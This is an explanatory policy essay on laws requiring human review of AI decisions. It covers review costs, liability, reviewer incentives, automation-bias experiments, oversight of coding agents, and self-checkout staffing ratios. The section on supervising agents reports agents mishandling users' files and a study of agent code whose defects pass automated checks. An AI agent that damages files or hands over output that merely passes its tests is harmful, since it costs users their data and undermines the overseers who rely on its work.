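According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), Amazon fired roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018, out of about 2,500. A three-hour investigation of each case would have taken 900 hours, or less than half of one full-time job. Corroborating each one from the scanner data would have taken 75 hours. SB 947 also covers discipline, which is more common than dismissal. With ten warnings for every firing, investigating the warnings would have taken another 9,000 hours and cost $540,000, while corroborating them would have cost $45,000. In this example, the change of wording in the summer of 2026 therefore removed over 90 percent of the cost of the review, and probably much of its value.

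A review rule can also apply to only one kind of outcome, as in Washington's law on healthcare benefits, which covers denials but not approvals. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims, wants to deny 10 percent of them, and pays a doctor $30 for each ten-minute review. Reviewing the denials costs $300,000, compared with $3 million for all the claims. The rule makes denying a claim more expensive, while using AI to approve one costs the same as before. The insurer would save money by paying a $25 claim without a review, even if the software had been right to reject it.

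Some European rules require human involvement even later. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform can remove posts automatically but must involve qualified staff when users complain. If users complain about one removal in a hundred, this costs about a hundredth as much as having staff check every removal.

Enforcement determines whether firms bear these costs. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If that were the only consequence, an employer would save money by skipping a $15 corroboration when the chance of being caught was below 3 percent, or a $180 investigation when it was below 36 percent. The real deterrent is larger because a violation can also lead to damages, including punitive damages, and an order to reinstate the worker. But workers can't sue under the law themselves, so they depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public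 prosecutor to take up the case.

Once the enforcer shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline someone, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system. This provision helps the enforcer because many employers could otherwise claim that the software was a minor factor.

### Who supports these laws, and why

Unions wrote or sponsored many of the strongest bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists it and the California Nurses Association as sponsors of AB 2575, a bill on clinical software. Unions of utility workers and engineers are among the sponsors of SB 1011. Khan and Bernhardt reviewed dozens of human-in-the-loop bills in 2025 and found that civil society groups, rather than unions, had sponsored many of them. Professional associations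 and consumer groups often join the coalitions behind such bills because they want a qualified person to be responsible for decisions about health, education and public benefits.

Supporters mainly argue that software makes mistakes that somebody close to the work would notice. The Assembly committee cites a company whose in-van cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost their bonuses as a result. Supporters of SB 947, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also cited a 2025 survey by the company ResumeBuilder. It found that 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and that a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. A commercial survey is weak evidence of how common automated firing is, but the van camera penalties are the sort of error a reviewer could catch.

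Unions also want to keep skills and authority with workers. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, argues that hospitals shouldn't rely exclusively on AI to do things "quicker and cheaper." Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation, argues that "bosses should have souls." Someone who accepts that would want a person to decide whether to fire an employee, even if software made fewer mistakes.

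Business groups object mostly to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that SB 947 regulates low-risk tools along with dangerous ones and could discourage technology that reduces bias. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, partly because it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools." In 2026, he vetoed SB 903, which would have allowed AI to score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. In his veto message, he objected to, among other things, requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions.

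In *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace*, Kelley and Rogers argue that legislators have rushed to send a message, and that discrimination law already applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They point to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which requires audits and notices. The agency that enforces it can't open investigations itself and had reported no complaints as of 2024. Their example is a fair warning about laws that rely on complaints from people who may not know software was involved. SB 947 somewhat reduces this problem because it requires employers to notify affected workers and allows the Labor Commissioner to investigate. Existing discrimination law also doesn't help a worker who was fired because of a broken scanner, since a mistake isn't necessarily discrimination.

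A more serious suspicion is that some of these laws protect jobs in the name of safety. The full title of SB 1011 includes both "AI Safety" and "Workforce Protection." A law that reserves a task for people usually applies however well AI performs it, whereas a rule meant only for safety would be relaxed once the AI was demonstrably safer. SB 947 lets a union waive its protections in a collective agreement, which would be odd for a rule meant only to prevent errors. The politics add to the suspicion. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions said their support for a Newsom presidential campaign would depend partly on nine AI bills. Newsom signed seven of them.

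Supporters have good replies to some of this. A union can waive SB 947 only if its contract provides other protection from algorithmic management, so a waiver isn't meant to leave members unprotected. The law also mainly protects workers whom software has flagged for dismissal, and preventing a wrongful dismissal both protects a job and prevents an error. A union's interest in jobs doesn't make its safety argument wrong, since nurses who want to keep their jobs may also be right that a monitoring system misses sick patients.

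The texts of these laws are a better guide than their sponsors' motives. SB 1011 requires time, expertise and freedom from retaliation, which would be pointless if its sponsors only wanted to fill posts. A ban on replacing a profession with AI is harder to defend as a safety measure, unless there is evidence that AI does the work worse. Khan openly describes such laws as protecting both workers' jobs and their right to perform the most essential parts of those jobs.

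### Rules that lapse after a human review

Some laws give firms a reason to have a person look at AI output. Khan describes bills that waive the duty to disclose AI use if there has been any human review, for example of a healthcare document. California already has a similar rule, which requires clinics to attach a disclaimer to messages generative AI writes about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

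The exemption makes sense if the provider reads carefully, because the patient then gets a message that a clinician has checked. But it gives the clinic a reason to buy the cheapest review that qualifies. If a clinic thinks the disclaimer costs it 50 cents per message in lost trust, it will pay 30 cents for a ten-second glance but not $4 for a two-minute reading. The patient loses the disclaimer with either review. Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and rights, called the general problem "quasi-automation" in 2019. SmarterArticles quotes his warning that rules for fully automated decisions stop applying when people rubber-stamp them.

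Legislators can reduce the problem by changing what triggers the duty. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* describes a law whose duties begin on January 1, 2027. The law exempts tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review, but it still applies if the output is more than a trivial factor in an employment decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring candidates. An employer therefore still has duties under the law if a manager worked from a ranked list before signing off on the decision.

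The EU's AI Act generally requires publishers to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that omits the label on these grounds has to answer for what it prints, which makes a careless review riskier.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator," as Elish puts it in a passage quoted by SmarterArticles. The operator may have had little control over the system, but was the last person who could have stopped it and is easier to identify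 than the many people who designed, bought and configured it.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the pedestrian's death. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but nobody else at Uber was charged over the design flaws that investigators had also criticized.

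Uber reached a settlement with members of the victim's family soon after the crash. One party can therefore take the blame while another pays compensation. This matters for judging review laws because a firm's reason to check its AI depends mainly on what the firm itself pays, even when a reviewer loses a license or a job. The worst arrangement for safety is one in which the reviewer takes the blame and also owes the compensation instead of the firm.

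Review laws can accidentally create crumple zones. A physician who must sign each denial becomes responsible for it, even if the insurer chose the software, set the threshold and allowed four minutes per file. SB 947 partly avoids this problem by penalizing the employer, so a human resources officer who corroborates a bad score doesn't owe the $500 penalty. The notice may still list the officer as the person to contact.

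### When a reviewer reduces what the firm pays

California's legislature tried to deal with this in AB 2575. Before the final vote, Khan described the bill as protecting health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. The final text was narrower and limited what companies could argue in court. According to CalMatters' summary, it covered anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed clinical decision software that allegedly harmed a patient. These defendants could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause," a later event so important that it ends the earlier party's responsibility.

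Suppose software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse gives it. Under existing California law, the developer can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still try to argue that the nurse should have caught the error, and that the nurse's failure to do so relieves the developer of responsibility. Because the first defense is unavailable, the developer has more reason to blame the nurse.

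Newsom vetoed AB 2575 the same day he signed SB 947. AB 2575 also banned retaliation against workers who used their own judgment, and Newsom objected that this would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. His veto message didn't mention the liability clause, as Nonalgorithmic points out. California clinicians therefore keep the final decision under AB 1979, but without the added protection for disagreeing with the software. A nurse may annoy the hospital that paid for the software by overriding it, or be blamed for following it when it is wrong.

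A company can still be liable when a person had the power to veto the decision. Courts are often reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and it is easy to foresee that a tired nurse will accept a mistaken recommendation. Employers are also normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a hospital gains little by blaming its own nurse. Blaming the reviewer is more likely to help a software developer, which doesn't employ the nurse, or a hospital whose doctors are independent and carry their own insurance.

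In a court where each party pays only its own share, a jury might assign 50 percent of the fault for a patient's $1 million of harm to the developer, 20 percent to the hospital, and 30 percent to the doctor who accepted the recommendation. If the doctor is independent, the developer and hospital together pay $700,000. If the hospital employs the doctor, it also covers the doctor's share, and the developer and hospital pay the full $1 million. A successful superseding-cause defense would reduce the developer's payment from $500,000 to nothing. The clause in AB 2575 would have ruled out that result, but it wouldn't by itself have stopped the jury from assigning 30 percent of the fault to the doctor.

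A reviewer can also reduce a firm's share of liability in less visible ways. In a negligence case, the firm can present its review procedure as evidence that it took reasonable care, even if the reviewers had no time to follow it. And if human review removes a duty to disclose AI use, some victims will never learn that software was involved and won't think to sue the company that made it. Legislators who require a reviewer therefore also need to prevent firms from reducing their liability in these ways.

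The EU has closed one of them for manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Most importantly for review, the manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If defective software recommends the tenfold dose, the developer owes the patient full compensation even if the nurse could have stopped it.

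The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan because of a bank's software has no claim under it. It applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but usually not to a hospital or employer that only uses the software. Victims have to sue those organizations under national law, which generally means proving fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A developer that compensates a patient may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, and the nurse's failure to override the software can matter again in that dispute.

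## How carefully required reviewers check AI output

A law can require a reviewer and decide who pays for mistakes without giving the reviewer much reason to check carefully. For example, a nurse who has approved several hundred correct doses in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and each check takes time away from patients. If the nurse then misses a tenfold dose, carelessness may not be the only reason.

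In the best-known example, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that the reviews came after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care.

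At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Ten-minute reviews would have taken 50,000 hours and, at the $30 per ten minutes assumed earlier for an insurer's doctors, cost $9 million instead of $18,000. The average may include a few careful reviews, but nobody can read a patient's file in a second, so most of the denials can have had almost no checking even though a doctor signed each one.

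Automation bias is a different problem from rubber-stamping. A reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. Such a reviewer may read the whole file and still miss the error, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough.

### Why better AI makes checking harder to pay for

Suppose a reviewer would need $1 to make up for the effort of reading a case carefully instead of glancing at it, and that a careful reading always reveals any error. The employer pays a reward for each error caught. If the AI errs once in 50 cases, the reviewer has to read 50 cases to earn one reward, so the reward must be at least $50. If the AI improves and errs once in 1,000 cases, the reward must be at least $1,000, even though each case takes the same effort to read.

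Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that a firm may respond by delaying better AI, letting the AI work unchecked, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

A higher reward per catch doesn't necessarily raise the employer's total bill. In the example, the expected reward stays at $1 per case because catches become rarer as the reward grows. But a reviewer who reads 100 cases a day would go from being paid two rewards a day to one every two weeks, which is discouraging. The employer would also have to confirm that each catch was a real error, since a $1,000 reward gives reviewers a strong incentive to invent one.

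The cost of getting reviewers to read carefully rises steeply as AI errors become rarer if the employer can observe only whether the final answer was right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyzes this case. If the AI makes one error in 50 cases, a reviewer who approves everything still submits the right answer in the other 49, so careful reading raises the chance of being paid by only 2 percentage points. The employer then has to pay $50 for every correct answer to make $1 of effort worthwhile. With one error in 1,000 cases, it has to pay $1,000 for every correct answer, or $1 million to find a single mistake. In general, the payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate.

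More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a long run of perfect answers, might cost less, but Yin and colleagues prove that the cost would still grow without limit as the AI improves. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, their lower bound on the cost grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. It rises by about 77 percent between the two error rates, and the actual cost could rise by more.

Both proofs assume that the employer can't take money from a reviewer. If reviewers owed $1,000 for every error they missed, a perfectly careful one would never pay, and the employer would only have to cover the $1 of effort per case. Few people would accept that contract, though the threat of dismissal works a little like it. The proofs also leave out professional pride and concern for the patient, which most employers probably rely on.

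Reviewers may even have reason to defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. In the model of Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person accepts the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*),

where the two probabilities are the chances of being right, *λ* is the cost of working out the answer, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is 6 cents, there is no penalty and the effort costs 1 cent. Someone who would be right 90 percent of the time should then accept the answer of any AI that is at least 73 percent accurate. This person isn't biased or confused, because being right more often isn't worth the trouble.

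Employers may also stop paying for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose a successful task is worth $100 to a firm. Careful work costs the worker $20 of effort and always succeeds, while minimal work costs $10 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. The firm pays only for success, so careful work raises the worker's chance of being paid by 30 percentage points. The payment must be about $33 to make the extra $10 of effort worthwhile, which leaves the firm $67.

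Suppose AI reduces the cost of minimal work to $3 and of careful work to $18. Careful work now costs the worker $15 more than minimal work, so the firm would have to pay $50 for it. If the worker could gain $10 by going elsewhere, the firm can instead pay $13 for minimal work, accept the failures, and earn $57 on average. The firm earns less than it did before AI, and the worker loses the extra pay that came with the careful job. The firm may be unable to prevent this if workers can start using AI on their own. If a review law requires only that a reviewer be present, the firm can still offer the $13 job.

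### Small differences in skill

Workers with the same incentives can differ greatly in how much they check AI output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. In the model, checking has diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task.

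In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gets 75 percent of tasks right and the AI gets 65 percent right. The worker gains 8 units from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and can do the task alone for, say, 1.3 units of effort. If this worker is bad at spotting AI errors, the best choice is to do everything by hand. As that skill gradually improves, the worker keeps doing everything by hand until the skill passes a threshold, then switches to handing every task to the AI. At the threshold, the worker catches only about 18 percent of the AI's errors, because further checking isn't worth the effort. The share of tasks done correctly falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. The worker would need nearly 1.8 times as much checking skill for the employer to get better results than without AI.

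A required reviewer often doesn't have this choice, because the employer has already given the task to the AI. Checking then rises smoothly with skill instead of jumping, but below a certain skill threshold, the reviewer's best choice is still not to check at all. Two reviewers with the same training certificate could fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and a law that requires only that reviewers be "trained" wouldn't distinguish between them.

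### Experiments with older AI

The usual evidence that better AI makes people less careful is a 2022 experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each by the applicants' math ability. The applications came from data on people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right 85 percent of the time, one that was right 75 percent of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

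Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI and followed its advice more often. Their judgments were also slightly less accurate. The finding about time is more convincing than the one about accuracy, which was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua used a score that included how confident recruiters were in each decision.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters chose correctly about 72 percent of the time without AI, 75 percent with the weaker AI and 74 percent with the better one. He doubts that the difference would replicate, because the two groups' treatment differed only slightly and the result was barely statistically significant. He also notes that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, and this wording, rather than the accuracy figures, may have caused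 the effect. More importantly, he points out that the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time on its own. The recruiters may have put in too little effort, but they also overruled the AI when they shouldn't have.

Radiologists made a similar mistake. In an experiment with several hundred radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues gave some of them access to an AI that was better than about three quarters of the group. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, those with access did no better on average than those without. They responded to the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as separate evidence, even though they and the AI had often looked at the same information, and this hurt their performance when the AI was uncertain.

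People may reject good AI advice just to look competent. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with a reason to care about their image followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time, yet the answers they substituted were right only about 25 percent of the time. An employer that treats overrides as proof of diligence could encourage the same behavior.

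In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on evidence about older algorithms, he concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps agencies justify using flawed software. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that people can oversee a system before adopting it.

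### People supervising AI agents

In those experiments, the AI made a single prediction that a person could accept or reject. An agent may instead return a finished program, and the reviewer has to work out what could be wrong with it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew some Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automated checks but violated a less obvious requirement. In two others, the code visibly failed the checks, and in the last two it was correct. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

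Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most did some checking, but it was often too general to have exposed the defect. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support the idea that reviewers need to know the work itself, and are a reason to worry about anything that erodes their skills.

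Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven tasks are weak evidence, but the pattern would matter in an ordinary job, where a reviewer may go through hundreds of correct outputs between failures. The agent in the experiment was also wrong in two thirds of the tasks, which gave people far more reason to be suspicious than a good commercial agent would.

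Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing. Agents often ask for permission before they act, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on a setting that approved every action automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user might have approved it. Incident reports can't show how often a request for permission prevented damage, but they do show why the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight.

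Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result of so many requests "approval fatigue." They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption failed in the Python experiment.

Few studies have yet examined people overseeing agents in their actual jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on AI oversight as conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and research in real settings as only beginning. There is no reliable estimate yet of the share of an agent's errors that a typical paid reviewer catches.

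### When people catch the errors

Reviewers have done better when they had information the software lacked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child abuse used software that scored the risk in each case, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case. A reviewer who checks a warehouse firing using only the scanner log has no other information to compare it with.

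A person and an AI can also do better together when the AI supplies information the person lacks. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which an AI interviewed job candidates. Candidates shortlisted with information from those interviews passed a final interview with a person 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The final interviewers didn't know which group a candidate came from. The 20-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, an AI recruitment company. The experiments didn't test whether recruiters could catch the AI's mistakes, but the results fit Moehring's suggestion that a slightly weaker AI may help a person more if it draws on information the person doesn't already have.

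Reviewers also catch errors more easily when a warning accompanies them. In the Python experiment, participants readily recognized faulty code when the automated checks failed and a comment explained the problem. A firm can therefore improve human review by buying better tests, but a token tax would make those tests more expensive if AI runs them.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares five ways to make reviewers more careful. It assumes a reviewer who costs $60 an hour and normally spends two minutes on each case, so 1,000 cases cost $2,000 to review. All the numbers are hypothetical.

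| Remedy | Form it takes in the example | Added cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 50 extra cases with known errors and a $20 bonus for each one caught | $1,100, plus the cost of preparing them |
| Judgment before seeing the AI's answer | Ten minutes per case instead of two | $8,000 |
| Caseload cap | At most six cases an hour | $8,000 |
| Audit of approvals | A second person spends ten minutes on each of 20 approved cases | $200 |
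| Protected authority to override | Ten extra minutes to explain each of 30 overrides | $300 |

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to solve the incentive problem. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of cases and pays a bonus to reviewers who correct it. If about one case in 20 is planted and the bonus is $20, careful reading earns a reviewer about $1 per case, which is enough to justify the effort. That amount stays the same however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own, so the bonuses cost about $1,000 for 1,000 cases, whereas paying for correct answers would have cost $1 million.

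So far, Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers, who respond to money exactly as the theory assumes. The simulated task was to label survey and protein data well enough to estimate a statistic. Their method cost roughly 70 to 80 percent less than the alternatives for the same precision. This shows that the mathematics works, but not how a tired claims doctor would respond. Airports have used a similar idea for years by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff watch.

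The planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize them and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI actually made and people later corrected. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer also has to withdraw it before it affects a patient or applicant. Planting convincing errors is fairly easy with insurance claims, but planting one in a week of an agent's work could take an expert many hours.

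Planted errors also measure how well people review. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A regulator could ask a firm for this figure, which would be much more informative than reviewers' signatures.

Holstein and colleagues tested a different kind of bonus on people. They asked 180 participants to identify what was in 30 distorted images with the help of an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, but could get an extra 6 for solving an image themselves when the AI had low confidence. The maximum in every group was £1.80.

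The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results. The flat bonus made people less accurate because they pursued the extra money. It paid them to ignore the AI even when the AI was probably right. Employers therefore need some idea of where people are better than the AI before they pay them to disagree with it. The experiment used small sums and an unfamiliar task, so it is only weak evidence about professionals.

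Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the AI's answer addresses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that design features that made people think before relying on the AI reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A larger objection is that reviewers who judge first do most of the task themselves, which removes most of the saving from using AI. An employer could require a first judgment in a random tenth of cases, which would cost $800 in the example instead of $8,000, but the other cases would lose the protection.

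A caseload cap gives reviewers time to check carefully but doesn't ensure that they do. A doctor limited to six claims an hour can still approve each one in a second and spend the rest of the hour on something else. The evidence for caps is also mostly indirect. Participants in the Python experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But anyone who finds a defect also has to fix it, so some of the extra time resulted from finding the defect rather than helping them find it.

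Reviewers may catch more errors in the same number of hours if they focus on the cases where the AI is least confident. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 16 of them are among the 200 cases where it is least confident. Suppose also that a two-minute review catches 30 percent of errors and a ten-minute review catches 80 percent. Reviewing every case for two minutes takes about 33 hours and catches 6 errors. Reviewing only those 200 cases for ten minutes each takes the same time and catches about 13. This also eases the incentive problem, because the reviewer finds an error in about one case in 16 instead of one in 167.

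This works only if the AI's confidence reliably predicts its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. A law that requires the same review for every decision gives firms no reason to prefer the second system. But such a law also protects people whose cases the AI gets wrong with high confidence. Without it, four of the 20 errors in the example would reach no reviewer.

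Auditing approvals costs little, but it becomes less useful as AI improves. If reviewers approve everything and one output in 1,000 is wrong, an audit of 200 approvals has only an 18 percent chance of including an error. Most audits would therefore find nothing wrong with a careless reviewer's approvals. Auditors can instead check whether reviewers catch planted errors, or whether they opened the file and how long it stayed open.

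Records like these can reveal extreme cases, such as 1.2 seconds per denial, but they can't prove that a review was good. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart activity. More typing or cursor movement wasn't a sign of better review. People who fixed the silent defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A firm that rewarded visible activity could therefore discourage careful review.

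Authority to override is easy to grant formally, and many review laws already do so in some form. Protecting the people who use it is harder. The main evidence that protection matters comes from Robodebt's targets and the Polish job centers where managers forbade overrides, since none of the experiments here put a participant's job at risk. An employer that removes such pressure also has to accept some bad overrides. The recruiters with the better AI were completely free to disagree with it, and by Collins's calculation they lowered the success rate from 85 percent to 74 percent.

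## Staffing ratios for automated checkouts, vehicles and control rooms

A staffing ratio limits how many machines one worker looks after. It is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to count people and machines. Governments have long set minimum staffing for trains, cockpits and hospital wards, and a few US cities now do the same for self-checkout kiosks.

A staffing ratio works like a fixed charge on each machine. If a worker costs *w* dollars an hour and may look after *n* machines, the charge is *w*/*n* dollars for each hour a machine runs. The table is based on an assumed labor cost of $25 an hour, including payroll taxes and benefits.

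| Machines per worker | Cost per machine-hour | Cost per machine-year, running nonstop | Most attention each machine can get per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8.33 | $73,000 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | $2.50 | $21,900 | 6 minutes |
| 40 | $0.63 | $5,475 | 1.5 minutes |

Because the charge doesn't depend on use, it falls most heavily on machines that are often idle. At one worker per three kiosks, a kiosk that serves 20 customers an hour costs 42 cents per customer to supervise, and one that serves five costs $1.67. The charge doesn't depend on the machine's quality either. If a software update cuts the share of purchases that need help from 10 percent to 2 percent, the supervisor has a fifth as much to do, but the store pays the same wage, so it can't recover the price of the update by cutting supervision. It may still buy the update to reduce its losses.

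The last column shows the maximum for a worker with no other duties. Someone who looks after three kiosks but spends 40 minutes of each hour running a cash register has less than seven minutes for each kiosk, the same as a full-time supervisor of nine kiosks. A law that sets a staffing ratio without restricting workers' other duties may therefore guarantee their wages without guaranteeing how much time they spend supervising.

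### Long Beach's checkout rule

Self-checkout kiosks are fairly simple machines that leave most of a cashier's work to the customer, but somebody still has to deal with missed scans, confused customers and theft. In April 2025, the city council of Long Beach, California, asked its staff to study a rule requiring one employee for every two kiosks. The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) Local 324, which represents grocery workers, sponsored the measure under the name "Safe Stores Are Staffed Stores." Derek Smith, the union's political director, said members sometimes had to watch five or six kiosks, according to LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation*. He said this made theft easier and left customers waiting for help. Councilwoman Tunua Thrash-Ntuk said employees should feel able to protect themselves from people who steal or harass them, according to CBS News' *Long Beach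 Vons closes self-checkout lanes after city passes new law*.

Long Beach had little evidence about theft at self-checkouts in its stores. In the memo *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*, city manager Modica (2025) told the council that supporters were relying on global surveys of retailers and on state and county crime data. Police records don't show whether a theft took place at a self-checkout. Reports of shoplifting in the city rose from 1,705 in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, but in early 2025 they were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024.

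Modica suggested that the council could allow three or four kiosks per employee, or drop the ratio, and the council chose three. Nobody appears to have tested how many kiosks a person can watch well, so the number looks like a compromise between the union's proposal and the stores' objections. Workers' views would also have fit a looser rule. In a survey of more than 6,000 self-checkout workers in America, Australia and Europe, 84 percent thought the best ratio was no more than six machines per person, but the largest group, 38 percent, were responsible for seven or more, according to ECR Retail Loss' *Insights from the Shop Floor*.

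The ordinance took effect on September 21, 2025. The law firm Seyfarth (2025) explains that the employee who supervises the kiosks can't have other work that would interfere with watching them. This closes the gap that the cash register example showed. Stores must also keep a staffed checkout lane open, limit self-checkout to 15 items, and send customers buying alcohol, tobacco or locked-up goods to a cashier. The rules cover drugstores and larger grocery stores. Employees and customers can sue, and a store can owe up to $1,000 per employee for each day it fails to fix a violation. The city preferred lawsuits to inspections partly because Modica estimated that enforcement by the city would take three to five more staff and $500,000 to $1 million.

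### Why stores turned the kiosks off

Within days, four Vons supermarkets closed their self-checkout lanes. Their parent company, Albertsons, said they could not operate the kiosks, according to ABC7's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025).

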